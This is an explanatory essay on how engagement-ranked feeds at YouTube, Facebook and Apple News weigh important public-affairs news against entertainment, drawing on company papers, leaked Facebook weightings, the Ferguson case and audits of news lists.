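More watch time does not always mean people are glad they watched. In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a 2021 post on the company's blog, Goodrow recalled staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to give a video they have watched one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. These ratings are a form of stated preference, but viewers give them after watching a video that the system had already chosen.

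Few people answer such surveys. Christakopoulou and colleagues (2020) reported a response rate of roughly 2 percent on a large recommendation system at Google. YouTube trains a model on the answers it gets to predict how everyone else would have rated each video, so most of the satisfaction ratings used in the ranking are predictions. It holds back some of the real answers from the training data to check the model's accuracy.

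*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong et al., 2019) described how YouTube combined satisfaction with engagement. For each of a few hundred candidate videos, the system predicted measures of engagement, such as clicks and time spent watching, and of satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and survey ratings. YouTube's engineers classed likes and dismissals as satisfaction, although both are also engagement. The system multiplied the predictions together, giving some more weight than others, and engineers tuned the weights by hand. Because the predictions were multiplied, a very poor predicted rating could lower the score of a video with a long expected watch time.

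A single network that makes all these predictions can make some of them badly, because the features that predict a click may be of little use for predicting a high rating. Zhao and colleagues gave the network several specialised parts, called experts, and combined their outputs differently for each prediction. In a live experiment, the version with eight experts increased time spent on recommended videos by 0.45 percent and satisfaction measured by survey by 3.07 percent, compared with a smaller conventional model. A conventional model that used the same amount of computation as the eight-expert version raised them by 0.1 and 1.89 percent. Better predictions thus improved both engagement and satisfaction, so a gain in one doesn't always require a loss in the other.

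The team also corrected for the extra clicks that videos get from being high in the list. During training, a small side network learned how much position contributed to each outcome, and the system then left position out when it ranked new videos. This raised the engagement measure by 0.24 percent.

Surveys would not necessarily move the evacuation notice above the stunt. Suppose that YouTube ranked the invented videos by valued watch time alone, and that every viewer of the notice gave it five stars. The stunt would still come first if only one in fifteen of its viewers rated it highly, since a fifteenth of 38.4 seconds is 2.56 seconds, slightly more than the notice's 2.4. A system like that of Zhao and colleagues could do better, because it predicts ratings separately and does not have to count them in minutes. The outcome would depend on the weights, which are not in the paper, and on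 whether people give high ratings to a video with instructions to leave home.

### YouTube's ranking in 2025 and 2026

YouTube has since replaced parts of the systems described in 2016 and 2019. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a model that learns how to combine the predictions, in place of a formula with tuned weights. YouTube introduced it first on the page where people watch videos and then on the home page and in Shorts, its short-video feed. The model assumes that people work down a list and, at each video, click, move on or leave. It ranks videos by this score:

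score = [chance of a click ÷ (chance of a click + chance of leaving)] × gain from a click

The gain is the future satisfaction expected if the person clicks, minus that expected if the person leaves the list. Someone who leaves still has value to the system because they may return through another part of YouTube. The first version raised the company's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21 percent, and allowing for people who leave added another 0.66 percent. The main reward is still satisfaction with videos watched on YouTube, so a real-world benefit such as escaping a flooded valley in time would count only through the videos the person watched afterwards.

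YouTube has also changed how it chooses which videos to rank. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that makes this choice. Engineers train it on clicked videos, selected using a reward they designed by hand. Clicks therefore still affect which videos are ranked, even though they no longer decide the final order.

Engineers have also had to correct the satisfaction predictions. People tend to give higher ratings to familiar videos, so a model trained on ratings favours channels they already watch. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction YouTube now uses, which divides each predicted rating by the average predicted rating for equally familiar videos. In tests, people watched more unfamiliar material while total watch time held steady. The correction could help a notice from a county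 emergency office whose channel few residents have opened, but it would help an unfamiliar stunt channel in the same way.

In its current guidance for creators, YouTube says its recommendation system has two goals: to help each viewer find videos they want to watch, and to maximise long-term viewer satisfaction. The signals it lists include clicks, watch time, likes, "not interested" feedback and survey responses. Search Engine Journal quotes Todd Beaupré of YouTube describing the home page as an attempt to find the content that will make a particular person happy that day. Both goals concern the individual viewer, regardless of how much is at stake for the public.

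### News shelves and the evacuation notice

YouTube would reply that the evacuation notice in the example does not have to compete with the stunt on watch time. The company shows news in separate rows, called shelves, including a breaking news shelf on the home page and a top news shelf in search results. In a 2021 post, Goodrow accepted that clicks, watch time and surveys are inadequate for news, and pointed out that people may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. He also told Tubefilter (2021) that satisfaction was the system's most important consideration "after responsibility".

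For news and information, YouTube adds a score for how authoritative a video is, which draws on information other than user actions. Human evaluators consider the expertise a video requires, the reputation of the speaker and the channel, and whether the video does what it promises. A model trained on their judgements scores all videos, and YouTube promotes news with higher scores.

But authority measures quality, not importance. A respected broadcaster's report on a royal wedding could score as highly as its report on a burst dam, since none of the questions Goodrow lists is about how many people a matter affects. Evaluators consider possible harm when they decide whether a video is "borderline", meaning close to breaking YouTube's rules, but YouTube uses their judgments to demote harmful videos. To promote a video because many lives depend on it, YouTube would need a separate score, like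 those some newsrooms use in their rankings.

A news shelf gives news a place on the page that does not depend on beating entertainment for watch time, though viewers can scroll past it. It can make up for watch-time ranking if its editors or software choose the right events and show them to the people who need to see them. That is harder for an evacuation of three villages than for a national election.

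YouTube's figures show that it can change what people watch when it overrides the usual signals. After it began demoting borderline videos in 2019, Americans spent 70 percent less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they did not subscribe to. The change to watch time had not solved the problem of sensational tabloid videos by itself, since YouTube noticed them on its home pages in 2015, three years after the change. Goodrow also reported that demoting salacious and tabloid material raised total watch time by 0.5 percent over two and a half months, which suggests that a platform can improve quality without losing engagement.

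There is much less evidence on important news. Goodrow wrote that watch time for authoritative news was "up dramatically", but gave no figure and did not separate the effect of the shelves from growing demand for news. Outside criticism has mostly been about whether people can get rid of videos they dislike. The non-profit Mozilla Foundation collected accounts from people who kept seeing unwanted videos after using YouTube's feedback tools. Because these people all had a complaint, their accounts can't show how common the problem is. The accounts also don't address whether anyone missed an urgent warning.

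A direct test would compare people in an area affected by a real emergency who had the news shelf with similar people there who did not. It would measure the share of each group who saw the official notice in time to act on it. Total watch time would be a poor measure, since a shelf that worked well might add less than a minute per person.

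## Facebook: Ferguson and the Ice Bucket Challenge, and the 2018 weights

The best-known case of a ranked feed that seemed to miss important news is Facebook's. On August 9, 2014, a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, a black eighteen-year-old. Protests there later grew into demonstrations across the United States. In the same weeks, Facebook filled with videos of the Ice Bucket Challenge, in which people tipped iced water over their heads to raise money for research on ALS, a fatal nerve disease. Most news editors would have put Ferguson first, because it concerned how the police treat citizens and events there were changing by the hour, though a count of deaths might rank ALS higher.

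### One user's two feeds

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci writes in *How News Flows on Social Media* that she first noticed the Ferguson protests on Twitter on the evening of August 13, when police arrived in armoured vehicles and snipers pointed guns at the crowd. She followed about a thousand accounts on Twitter, which still showed the newest posts first, and Ferguson soon dominated her feed. On Facebook, where she had a similar mix of friends, her feed that night was full of Ice Bucket Challenge posts and she found nothing about Ferguson.

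By the next morning, Ferguson dominated her Facebook feed too. Techdirt's *Free Speech, Filters, Algorithms & Net Neutrality* quotes a post in which she noted that many of the items seemed to date from the night before. So in her case, Facebook delayed the story by several hours but did not keep it out of her feed permanently.

Tufekci also switched Facebook to chronological order and found that some of her friends had been discussing the protests all along. This is the best evidence in the case, because her friends and their posts were the same under both orderings. Meta (then called Facebook) made the same comparison in 2020 with randomly assigned users. But Tufekci's check covers only one feed on one night, and it was hard to complete because Facebook kept switching her back to the ranked version.

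Twitter also used an algorithm in one part of its site, the list of trending topics. In 2014 Nieman Lab quoted Tufekci's observation that Ferguson trended in some places but not nationally. She thought this was probably because the algorithm favoured sudden spikes in discussion, while national discussion of Ferguson had been building for days.

Tufekci later suggested that without Twitter's chronological feed, the protests might never have reached the national agenda. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, in *Self-segregation on social networks and the implications for the Ferguson, MO story*, cites a Pew Research Center analysis that complicates this. Twitter users posted over 140,000 messages about Ferguson on the day of the shooting. Cable news did not report the shooting until August 11, but that was still two days before the night when Tufekci's Facebook feed left the story out.

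### What the referral figures measure

Data from SimpleReach, an analytics company that worked with about a thousand publishers, seemed to confirm what Tufekci had seen. Digiday's *Why Facebook is for ice buckets, Twitter is for Ferguson* reported these averages for stories published from August 7:

| Average per story | Ferguson | Ice Bucket Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook referrals | 256 | 2,106 |
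| Likes, shares and comments on Facebook | 518 | 796 |

Zuckerman adds that Facebook carried roughly eight times as many stories about Ferguson as about the Ice Bucket Challenge, and that each subject received a total of about 3.5 million referrals. These figures are consistent, since dividing 3.5 million by each subject's average referrals per story gives about 13,700 Ferguson stories and 1,700 Ice Bucket stories, a ratio of about eight.

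Zuckerman takes a referral to be an appearance on a Facebook user's screen, and so concludes that Facebook's algorithm promoted the average Ice Bucket story eight times as heavily. But Digiday calls Facebook a "traffic referrer", and publishers use the word for visits to their own sites. Mitchell (2013), in *Using Facebook to Grow Your Traffic*, a post on Facebook's own site, uses "social referrals" in this sense, and Parse.ly's *Social media metrics* defines them as page views that arrive from social platforms. A referral is therefore almost certainly a click-through, which depends on two things:

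referrals per story = exposures per story × click-through rate

An eightfold difference in referrals could mean that Facebook showed each Ice Bucket story eight times as often, or equally that it showed each one twice as often and people were four times as likely to click. SimpleReach's figures don't reveal how much of the difference came from what Facebook showed and how much from what people chose to click.

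The average number of readers per article also depends on how many articles there are. If two subjects attract the same number of readers but one has eight times as many articles, its articles will average an eighth as many readers each, however they are ranked. Zuckerman remarks that near-equal totals are hardly grounds for a controversy about censorship.

Ice Bucket stories received only about 1.5 times as many likes, shares and comments as Ferguson stories (second row of the table), which is further reason to doubt that Facebook showed them eight times as often. If it had, each exposure of a Ferguson story would have produced more than five times as many of these actions as each exposure of an Ice Bucket story, and a system that ranked by them should have moved Ferguson stories up. The gap in exposure was probably smaller than the gap in referrals, although some people may have shared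 the stories from publishers' sites without seeing them on Facebook.

All these numbers exclude the home videos that friends filmed and posted, which were most of what people meant by the Ice Bucket Challenge. An internal Facebook document that became public in 2016 fills part of this gap. According to Tufekci, it compared trends in August 2014 and showed that the challenge had overwhelmed the feed while posts about Ferguson trailed. The document supports her impression of what was on Facebook, but does not show how much of the difference the ranking caused.

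### Friends, controversy and the Like button

Zuckerman offers several explanations that don't require the ranking to disfavour serious news. The median Facebook user had about 200 friends, and many white users had few or no black friends. The Public Religion Research Institute estimated that 75 percent of white Americans had entirely white social networks, though other scholars dispute its method. People in such networks might have seen little about Ferguson however Facebook ranked their feeds, because few of their friends were posting about it.

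People may also have avoided posting about Ferguson. Zuckerman cites research by Keith Hampton and colleagues, who found that people were half as likely to raise a controversial subject on Facebook or Twitter as in person, unless they thought their friends agreed with them. A user unsure what her friends thought of the police might post an ice bucket video and nothing about Ferguson. Facebook's search was also poor. Anyone who searched for "Ferguson" got a list of people with that surname, whereas Twitter users could follow the hashtag and then the witnesses who were using it.

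Tufekci's own explanation is based on the signals that Facebook collected. In 2014 the quickest way to respond to a post was the Like button, and few people want to "like" a teenager's death. It is easier to like a video of a friend being drenched in iced water, and the challenge also produced comments and tags, which Facebook favoured along with videos. SimpleReach's averages fit this explanation only partly, since Ferguson stories drew about two likes, shares or comments per referral, while Ice Bucket stories drew fewer than one for every two referrals.

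Most of these explanations work together with the ranking. If a feed promotes posts that a person's friends are likely to share, a subject that friends are reluctant to share will rank low. Tufekci's switch to chronological order suggests that this happened in her feed, because it revealed friends' posts about Ferguson that she had not seen. A new ranking would have made no difference in a feed where nobody had posted about Ferguson.

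### How early engagement earns exposure

A post that few people see gets few responses, so it stays low in the feed and few people see it. Tufekci calls this an "algorithmic spiral of silence".

Chance can give one post many more likes than another that is equally appealing. Suppose each person who sees either of two posts has a 5 percent chance of liking it. The feed shows each post to 100 people, and by luck one gets seven likes and the other three. If the feed then divides the next 1,000 exposures in proportion to likes, the first post gets 700 exposures and about 35 more likes, and the second gets 300 and about 15. The first post then has about 42 likes and the second about 18.

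A system that uses likes per exposure would correct most of this error. The two posts' rates started at 7 and 3 percent and are now 5.25 and 4.5 percent. Modern feeds predict such rates, so they are less likely than a bestseller list to make an accidental lead permanent. The correction works only if the system keeps showing the post that fell behind, and for news it may come too late to help.

In 2006 Salganik, Dodds and Watts published the Music Lab experiment on this loop. According to *Of Songs and Men*, they offered 48 songs by little-known bands to 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers. One group could not see what others had downloaded. The researchers divided the rest at random among separate "worlds", each showing its own download counts, which started at zero. In eight of these worlds, the site listed the songs in order of downloads.

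The songs' outcomes became more unequal and less predictable as the influence of other people's choices grew. If popularity had followed appeal alone, the same songs would have won in every world. *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (2009) describes the relation between a song's quality and its success as weak. In one world that *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market* (2009) reports on, people had made 834 downloads. The top song had 81, one song had 3, and another had none.

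Sorting the list both moved popular songs higher and let people see that they were popular. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reviews later experiments that separated these two effects, one of which found that position contributed more than social influence to the unpredictability of success. In a follow-up, Salganik and Watts gave songs false initial download counts. This weakened the link between appeal and popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall, so a misleading ranking can also hurt the site that uses it.

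Music Lab shows that popularity can differ from what people would have chosen independently. A feed that relies on early responses may therefore show readers little important news, even if they prefer it. Music Lab can't show that the loop favours trivial subjects, because it tested only songs, which have little public importance.

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2025) tested a similar loop with political news. They first showed 432 Americans lists of ten articles in random order and asked them to open one. Each step up the list made an article about 9 percent more likely to be chosen, so the top article had a little over twice the chance of the bottom one. About half of the participants with strong views said they would share or like what they had read, compared with 30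 to 40 percent of the others.

The main experiment had 1,534 participants, and each one's choices changed the list of articles that later participants saw. In the baseline version, everyone shared one list and each click added one point to an article's score. In the other version, a click followed by a like or share added 101 points, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants each had their own list. Participants in this version clicked about 20 percent more on articles from the far end of their own side, and these extra clicks mostly replaced clicks on centrist articles.

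The versions differed in two ways, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from rewarding likes and shares. In the researchers' simulations, separate lists had the larger effect of the two. All ten articles in a list covered the same event, so the importance of the subject never varied. The experiment shows that rewarding likes and shares gives more influence to the people who like and share most, and D'Ignazi and colleagues connect this with a change Facebook made in 2018.

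### "Meaningful social interactions"

On January 11, 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would prioritise posts from friends, family and groups to encourage "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. The company also had another motive, according to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

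MSI was a points system. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports the values from an internal note dated December 21, 2017, for use in the first half of 2018. A like earned 1 point, and a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text earned 5. A reply to an event invitation earned 15, although Hagey and Horwitz give different figures. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. A comment counted as significant if it had at least about five different words.

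Facebook then multiplied the total by a number that reflected how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A stranger's comment of a few words therefore earned 9 points, eighteen times as many as a like from a fellow group member. The feed promoted posts that its models predicted would earn many points.

Facebook's data scientists had little more than a month to choose these numbers. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments in which some people got extra likes or comments to estimate how much more those people would then post. Both methods concern what people get out of responding to each other, not what readers need to know. A researcher quoted by Metz noted that the document doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts.

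A hostile comment counted as much as a friendly one in the ranking. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of his own company's post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". Many of its 16,000 comments came from people criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it. If all the comments qualified as significant, together they carried the same weight as 480,000 likes.

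Facebook changed the reaction weights several times. The table combines figures from Metz and from *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a *Washington Post* article based on the same leaked documents.

| Period | Like | "Love" and "sad" | "Angry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2018 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| From later in 2018 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before the autumn | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
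| From autumn 2020 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The *Post*'s headline singled out anger, and Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to that framing. For most of the period, "angry" had the same weight as "love", and people used it much less. A 2020 document recorded 429 million "angry" reactions a week, 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, "angry" reactions would have supplied under 2 percent of the points from these three buttons. They could still have decided the rank of the posts where they were concentrated.

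### What followed the change

Facebook's own researchers soon found problems. In surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. According to a memo that November, links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. In 2019 data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, "toxic" posts and low-quality news.

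Political parties told Facebook that they had adapted to the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 percent. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and they have an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for their own negativity, but researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

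Many publishers lost readers. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell 13 percent at BuzzFeed, 12 percent at ABC News and 46 percent at Breitbart, compared with the previous six months. These figures cover visits from all sources, so Facebook may not account for the whole decline. Peretti told Facebook that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform".

The 2018 change may have affected quality and importance differently. An outside report from 2019, cited by Nieman Lab (2021), found that the new ranking had pushed up politics and articles about abortion, religion and guns, much of which counts as public affairs. The change could have directed more attention to important subjects while favouring the most quarrelsome coverage of them.

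Weighting the angry reaction raised the same difficulty. Giving "angry" and "sad" five points each partly solved the problem Tufekci had identified in 2014, because people upset by a police killing now had a button that counted for more than a like. Some Facebook staff pointed out that posts that provoke anger might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. After Facebook cut the weight of "angry" to zero, its data scientists found that people saw less misinformation and less "disturbing" content, with no loss of activity. Some of the disturbing content may have been accurate news about disturbing events, but the published findings don't report such news separately.

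### The exception for civic and health posts

In spring 2020, Facebook reduced the "downstream MSI" part of a post's score for civic and health information. This part reflected how likely people were to comment on the post or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. The company's researchers had found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and tests had shown that the change reduced the spread of falsehoods.

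Here the importance of a subject affected the ranking by removing a boost. Suppose a post about a new voting rule scores 40 for the responses expected from a person's friends and 30 for those further down the chain, while a cooking video scores 35 and 20. The voting post leads by 70 to 55. Removing the downstream part for civic posts only cuts the voting post's score to 40, which puts it below the video even if it is accurate. The exception may have improved the average quality of civic posts while reducing the number that people saw.

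Facebook's integrity team, which worked on content quality, proposed extending the change to other subjects. Anna Stepanov, who presented the idea to Zuckerberg, wrote in April 2020 that he was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook was thus willing to give up some engagement on subjects where it thought errors were especially harmful, but much less willing elsewhere.

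### Facebook's defence

Facebook's public answer was mainly about polarisation. In *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff in autumn 2021, Facebook argued that polarisation in America began decades before social media, and that polarisation had fallen in several countries with high social media use. Facebook added that polarising content also spreads on messaging services that have no ranking. It defended the 2018 change as the product of research on well-being, but accepted that people had become more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views.

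These are reasonable objections to the claim that one ranking change divided a country, but they don't address the narrower complaint in Facebook's own documents that the formula gave publishers and political parties an incentive to provoke. On that point, Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that a team was working to limit the damage. A spokeswoman also told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", because Facebook had already ranked posts by likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested it three times before launch.

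### Less politics, then more

In February 2021, a month after the attack on the US Capitol, Facebook began tests that reduced political content in users' feeds. Stepanov and Gupta (2021), in *Political Content in Feeds*, explained that users did not want politics to take over their feeds, although political content made up only about 3 percent of what Americans saw on Facebook. The tests exempted official government content and COVID-19 information from health authorities.

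From August 2021, Facebook gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts, and more to how likely they were to give negative feedback. It warned that the change would affect news about public affairs more widely. In July 2022 the company, by then called Meta, applied the lower weight on comments and shares worldwide. In 2023 it reported relying more on surveys about what people found informative or worth their time.

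Meta was now giving what people said they wanted priority over what they did, as many critics of engagement ranking recommend. Attention to public affairs fell sharply as a result. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, studied 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations. Reactions per post fell by about 78 percent between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to 21 pages belonging to restaurants, shops, sports leagues and entertainment companies, including Walmart and Netflix, rose by 78 percent. Relative to those pages, news fell to about an eighth of its earlier level.

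The news organisations did not post less, and visits to their websites held roughly steady, so a general loss of interest in news is an unlikely explanation. The dates of the sharp drops fit Meta's announcements only loosely. One came in April 2022, about six weeks before Meta announced it was expanding the tests, and another in mid-2023, close to the start of its block on news in Canada. Low-quality outlets lost the most, so the average quality of the remaining news probably rose.

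Reactions are an indirect measure of what people saw. Giglietto (2026), in *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, had access to Meta's counts of views, meaning appearances on a screen for at least a quarter of a second. These are the averages per post for 281 Italian members of parliament who were elected in both 2018 and 2022:

| Period | Views | Reactions |
|---|---|---|
| January to September 2021 | 53,368 | 948 |
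| September 2021 to December 2022 | 26,079 | 669 |
| January 2023 to March 2025 | 14,869 | 397 |
| March to November 2025 | 34,918 | 1,200 |

Views fell by 72 percent, and the decline began about ten months before Meta announced the worldwide change. Part of the second fall may have happened because people naturally lost interest after the Italian election of September 2022. The table also shows that reactions can mislead as a measure of exposure. By late 2025, reactions were 27 percent above their original level, but views had recovered to only 65 percent of theirs.

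Giglietto also tracked 146 accounts that he classed as extremist, many of them hostile to vaccines and the mainstream media. Their views per post fell by 24 percent between the first and third periods, but they posted about 60 percent more often, so their total weekly views rose from 43 million to 49 million. Those of the re-elected members fell from 128 million to 25 million. Posting more can offset a penalty on each post, but the elected politicians either could not or would not post more.

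Meta extended the limits to recommendations on Instagram and Threads in 2024, according to KQED's *How to opt out of Meta's political content limit*. It reversed this policy on January 7, 2025. Xinhua's *Meta to phase back in political content on Facebook, Instagram, Threads* (2025) reported that the company wanted to meet demand for political content and would recommend more of it based on personal signals. Talaga and colleagues found that reactions to news nearly doubled, from 633 to 1,193 per post, in a period that began around December 2024. Only low- and medium-quality outlets gained. The data end in mid-February 2025, so the increase may have been a brief effect of the new Trump administration's first weeks.

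The reversal still stood in 2026. Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content* states that the company will treat posts about laws, elections and social topics more like any others, and may recommend them from accounts that people don't follow. Users can change a setting if they want less. Meta (2026) says its approach to the American midterm elections allows free expression and supports civic participation. The amount of public affairs in a feed again depends largely on what the user seems to like, so a person who seldom responds to news about court rulings may see little of it, even when the rulings affect them.

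## Apple News: stories chosen by editors beside stories chosen by an algorithm

Apple News, which comes with every iPhone, allows a rough comparison between stories chosen by editors and stories chosen by an algorithm. No such comparison exists for Facebook's feeds in August 2014. In 2019 the American edition of Apple News opened with Top Stories, a short list that staff editors picked. Further down was Trending Stories, which an algorithm selected and ranked. Both lists ran in the same app on the same days and drew partly on the same publishers, so a quiet news week or a different audience can't explain the differences between them.

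A place in Top Stories, the list chosen by editors, could bring a publisher many readers. Apple reported 85 million active users for Apple News in January 2019, and on some days Top Stories brought the news site Vox more than half of its traffic.

### Sixty-two days of headlines

Jack Bandy and Nicholas Diakopoulos of Northwestern University audited both lists from March 9 to May 9, 2019, and Diakopoulos described the results in the Columbia Journalism Review (2019). Their script checked the app for new headlines every five minutes. To test whether Apple personalised Trending Stories, they compared the script's results with screenshots that people in different places took at the same moment. They found no sign that the list varied by reader or location, apart from a possible delay of a few minutes and the effect of blocking a source. Top Stories did not appear to be personalised either.

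| | Top Stories (editors) | Trending Stories (algorithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Articles collected | 1,268 | 3,144 |
| Average time before a story gave way to another | 7.2 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Number of outlets | 87 | 83 |
| Share of articles from the ten most frequent outlets | 55.7% | 74.8% |
| Local and regional outlets | 20 | 0 |

The algorithm replaced articles in Trending Stories steadily through the day, while the editors changed Top Stories in the morning, at midday, in the afternoon and in the evening. Trending Stories ran two and a half times as many articles as Top Stories but took them from slightly fewer outlets. Only 40 of the 130 outlets appeared on both lists. CNN, Fox News and *People* were the leading sources in Trending Stories, and the editors used Fox News far less.

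Trending headlines tended to be about celebrities, Donald Trump and his family, or something shocking. At least eleven of the 3,144, or about one in 290, contained the phrase "florida man", an American byword for bizarre local crime. Typical phrases in Top Stories were "affordable care act", "measles cases" and "sanctuary cities". Trending clearly leaned more towards celebrity and shock, but the size of the difference is unclear because Diakopoulos's article gives typical phrases instead of the share of stories on each topic.

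### What the comparison can prove

Apple has not published the formula behind Trending Stories. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 12, the version then in use, describes them as stories "popular with other News readers". Popularity could mean clicks, reading time, shares or a sudden rise in any of these, so the audit can't link the celebrity news to a particular metric.

Apple may also have excluded stories already in Top Stories from Trending Stories. If so, the biggest hard news would not have appeared there however many people read it, and the list would have made readers' tastes seem lighter than they were.

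The two lists also had different purposes. Diakopoulos compares them to sections of a newspaper and notes that readers had to scroll past the editors' hard news to reach the lighter stories. An editor filling an entertainment page would also choose stories about celebrities. The audit is good evidence that a popularity-based list gave light subjects more exposure than editors did. It can't establish that this left Apple's readers worse informed, because it recorded what the app displayed, not what people read.

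### The same lists in October 2025

AllSides, a company that rates the political slant of news outlets, recorded both lists at ten each morning from October 6 to 19, 2025. *Apple News Bias Analysis, 2025* (Weinzierl and Mastrine, 2025) is about slant, but it includes all 166 headlines, 82 from Top Stories and 84 from Trending Stories, so their topics can be roughly compared.

Eleven headlines in Top Stories named Israel, Gaza or Hamas, and eight mentioned the US government shutdown. Trending Stories had one of each. Top Stories reported all six Nobel Prizes, while the word "Nobel" appeared twice in Trending Stories, both times in headlines about comedians mocking Trump for not winning one. In all, eight trending headlines were about late-night comedians' remarks on Trump.

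On October 9, Top Stories carried "Israel and Hamas sign Gaza ceasefire and hostage agreement", while Trending Stories included a report on a cage fighter's wedding "under hail of gunfire and roar of motorbikes". On October 6, the editors chose a story about the Nobel Prize in medicine, awarded for discoveries about the immune system, while the trending list included one about Kate Middleton apologising to young fans for not wearing a gown.

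It is unclear whether an algorithm still chose the trending stories in 2025. Weinzierl and Mastrine write that Apple's editors pick both lists, but the Apple support page they quote mentions only "Top Stories or other groups" that editors curate. If editors did pick both, the 2025 headlines reflect two editorial briefs and are not evidence about algorithms. The 2019 audit is therefore still the better evidence about them, although it describes the app as it was seven years ago.

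Some trending stories in 2025 mattered more than some of the editors' choices. On October 17, Top Stories included an article about a Roman artefact found in a New Orleans garden, while Trending Stories reported that *Consumer Reports* had found lead in sixteen popular protein powders. Two days later, Top Stories included the theft of jewels from the Louvre, and Trending Stories included an article on risk factors for dementia. Judged by deaths, the measure used earlier for press coverage, dementia matters far more than stolen jewels. Health advice is soft news by most definitions, but some of it is more useful than the day's political news.

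Google (2026) announced in February that an update to Discover, its personalised feed of articles, would show less sensational content and clickbait, and more in-depth work from sites with expertise in a subject. It said people in its tests found the feed more useful, but gave no figures. Expertise, like the authority that YouTube scores, indicates quality rather than importance. Google's own example of a site with expertise is a local news site with a strong gardening section.

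### The editors' own preferences

Editors' choices are an imperfect measure of importance too. In April 2019, a federal judge in Oregon blocked a rule against abortion referrals at publicly funded clinics. Apple's editors featured a report by *The Hill*, a national outlet, that linked to *The Oregonian*, which had published the story first but not in Apple's proprietary format. Local and regional outlets supplied 8.3 percent of Top Stories during the audit, and half of those articles came from the *Los Angeles Times*.

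Other research found the same preference for large publishers. Six outlets supplied 77 percent of Top Stories in Britain, according to the Tow Center for Digital Journalism's analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review. The centre's earlier study for the same publication found the *New York Times* in 60 percent of Apple's American newsletters. Enders Analysis' *Apple News* (2026) estimates that the app reaches about 14 million people a month in Britain, and attributes this reach to its default place on the iPhone and to editors' curation. National newspapers account for 55 percent of the time people spend on the app there, according to MacTech's (2026) summary of the research.

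Algorithms vary in how widely they spread their choices among news sources. *Trending Stories* was more concentrated than the editors' Top Stories, where twenty outlets supplied over 80 percent of the articles. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that twenty news sources received 67.3 percent of the citations from OpenAI's models, 31.9 percent from Google's and 28.5 percent from Perplexity's. The comparison with Apple News is loose, since a search tool answers many different questions and a front page has about six places.

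The main public dispute about Apple News concerns politics. In February 2026 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, wrote to Apple's chief executive about the app's choice of outlets. According to Fortune (2026), he was responding to a report by the Media Research Center, a conservative campaign group, that none of 620 top stories in January came from a conservative source. AppleInsider objected that the group had missed right-leaning outlets featured by Apple. *60 to 1* (Moon, 2026) presents the group's later count for a full year, in which right-leaning outlets supplied 81 of 6,849 stories from rated outlets, or about 1 percent, and left-leaning outlets supplied 71 percent.

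The 2025 headlines included four articles from right-leaning outlets, all in Trending Stories. An outlet's slant is a poor guide to how important its stories are, since a ceasefire matters equally whichever newspaper reports it. But editors who seldom use a group of outlets may miss important stories that only those outlets pursue.

### The gap between front pages and most-read lists

Boczkowski and Mitchelstein's research on the "news gap", introduced earlier, avoids some of the uncertainty about Apple's lists because it ranked readers' choices only by clicks. In a talk published by Nieman Lab, Boczkowski described how this worked at CNN, Yahoo, the *Chicago Tribune* and the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer*. Three times a day, the researchers recorded each site's ten most prominent stories and its ten most viewed. People then classified stories about politics, international news, business and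 economics as public affairs, and all other stories as non-public affairs.

At all four sites, the share of public affairs stories was at least ten percentage points higher among the editors' choices than among the readers'. On newspaper sites in six other countries, public affairs made up almost 60 percent of the editors' choices and 39 percent of the readers'.

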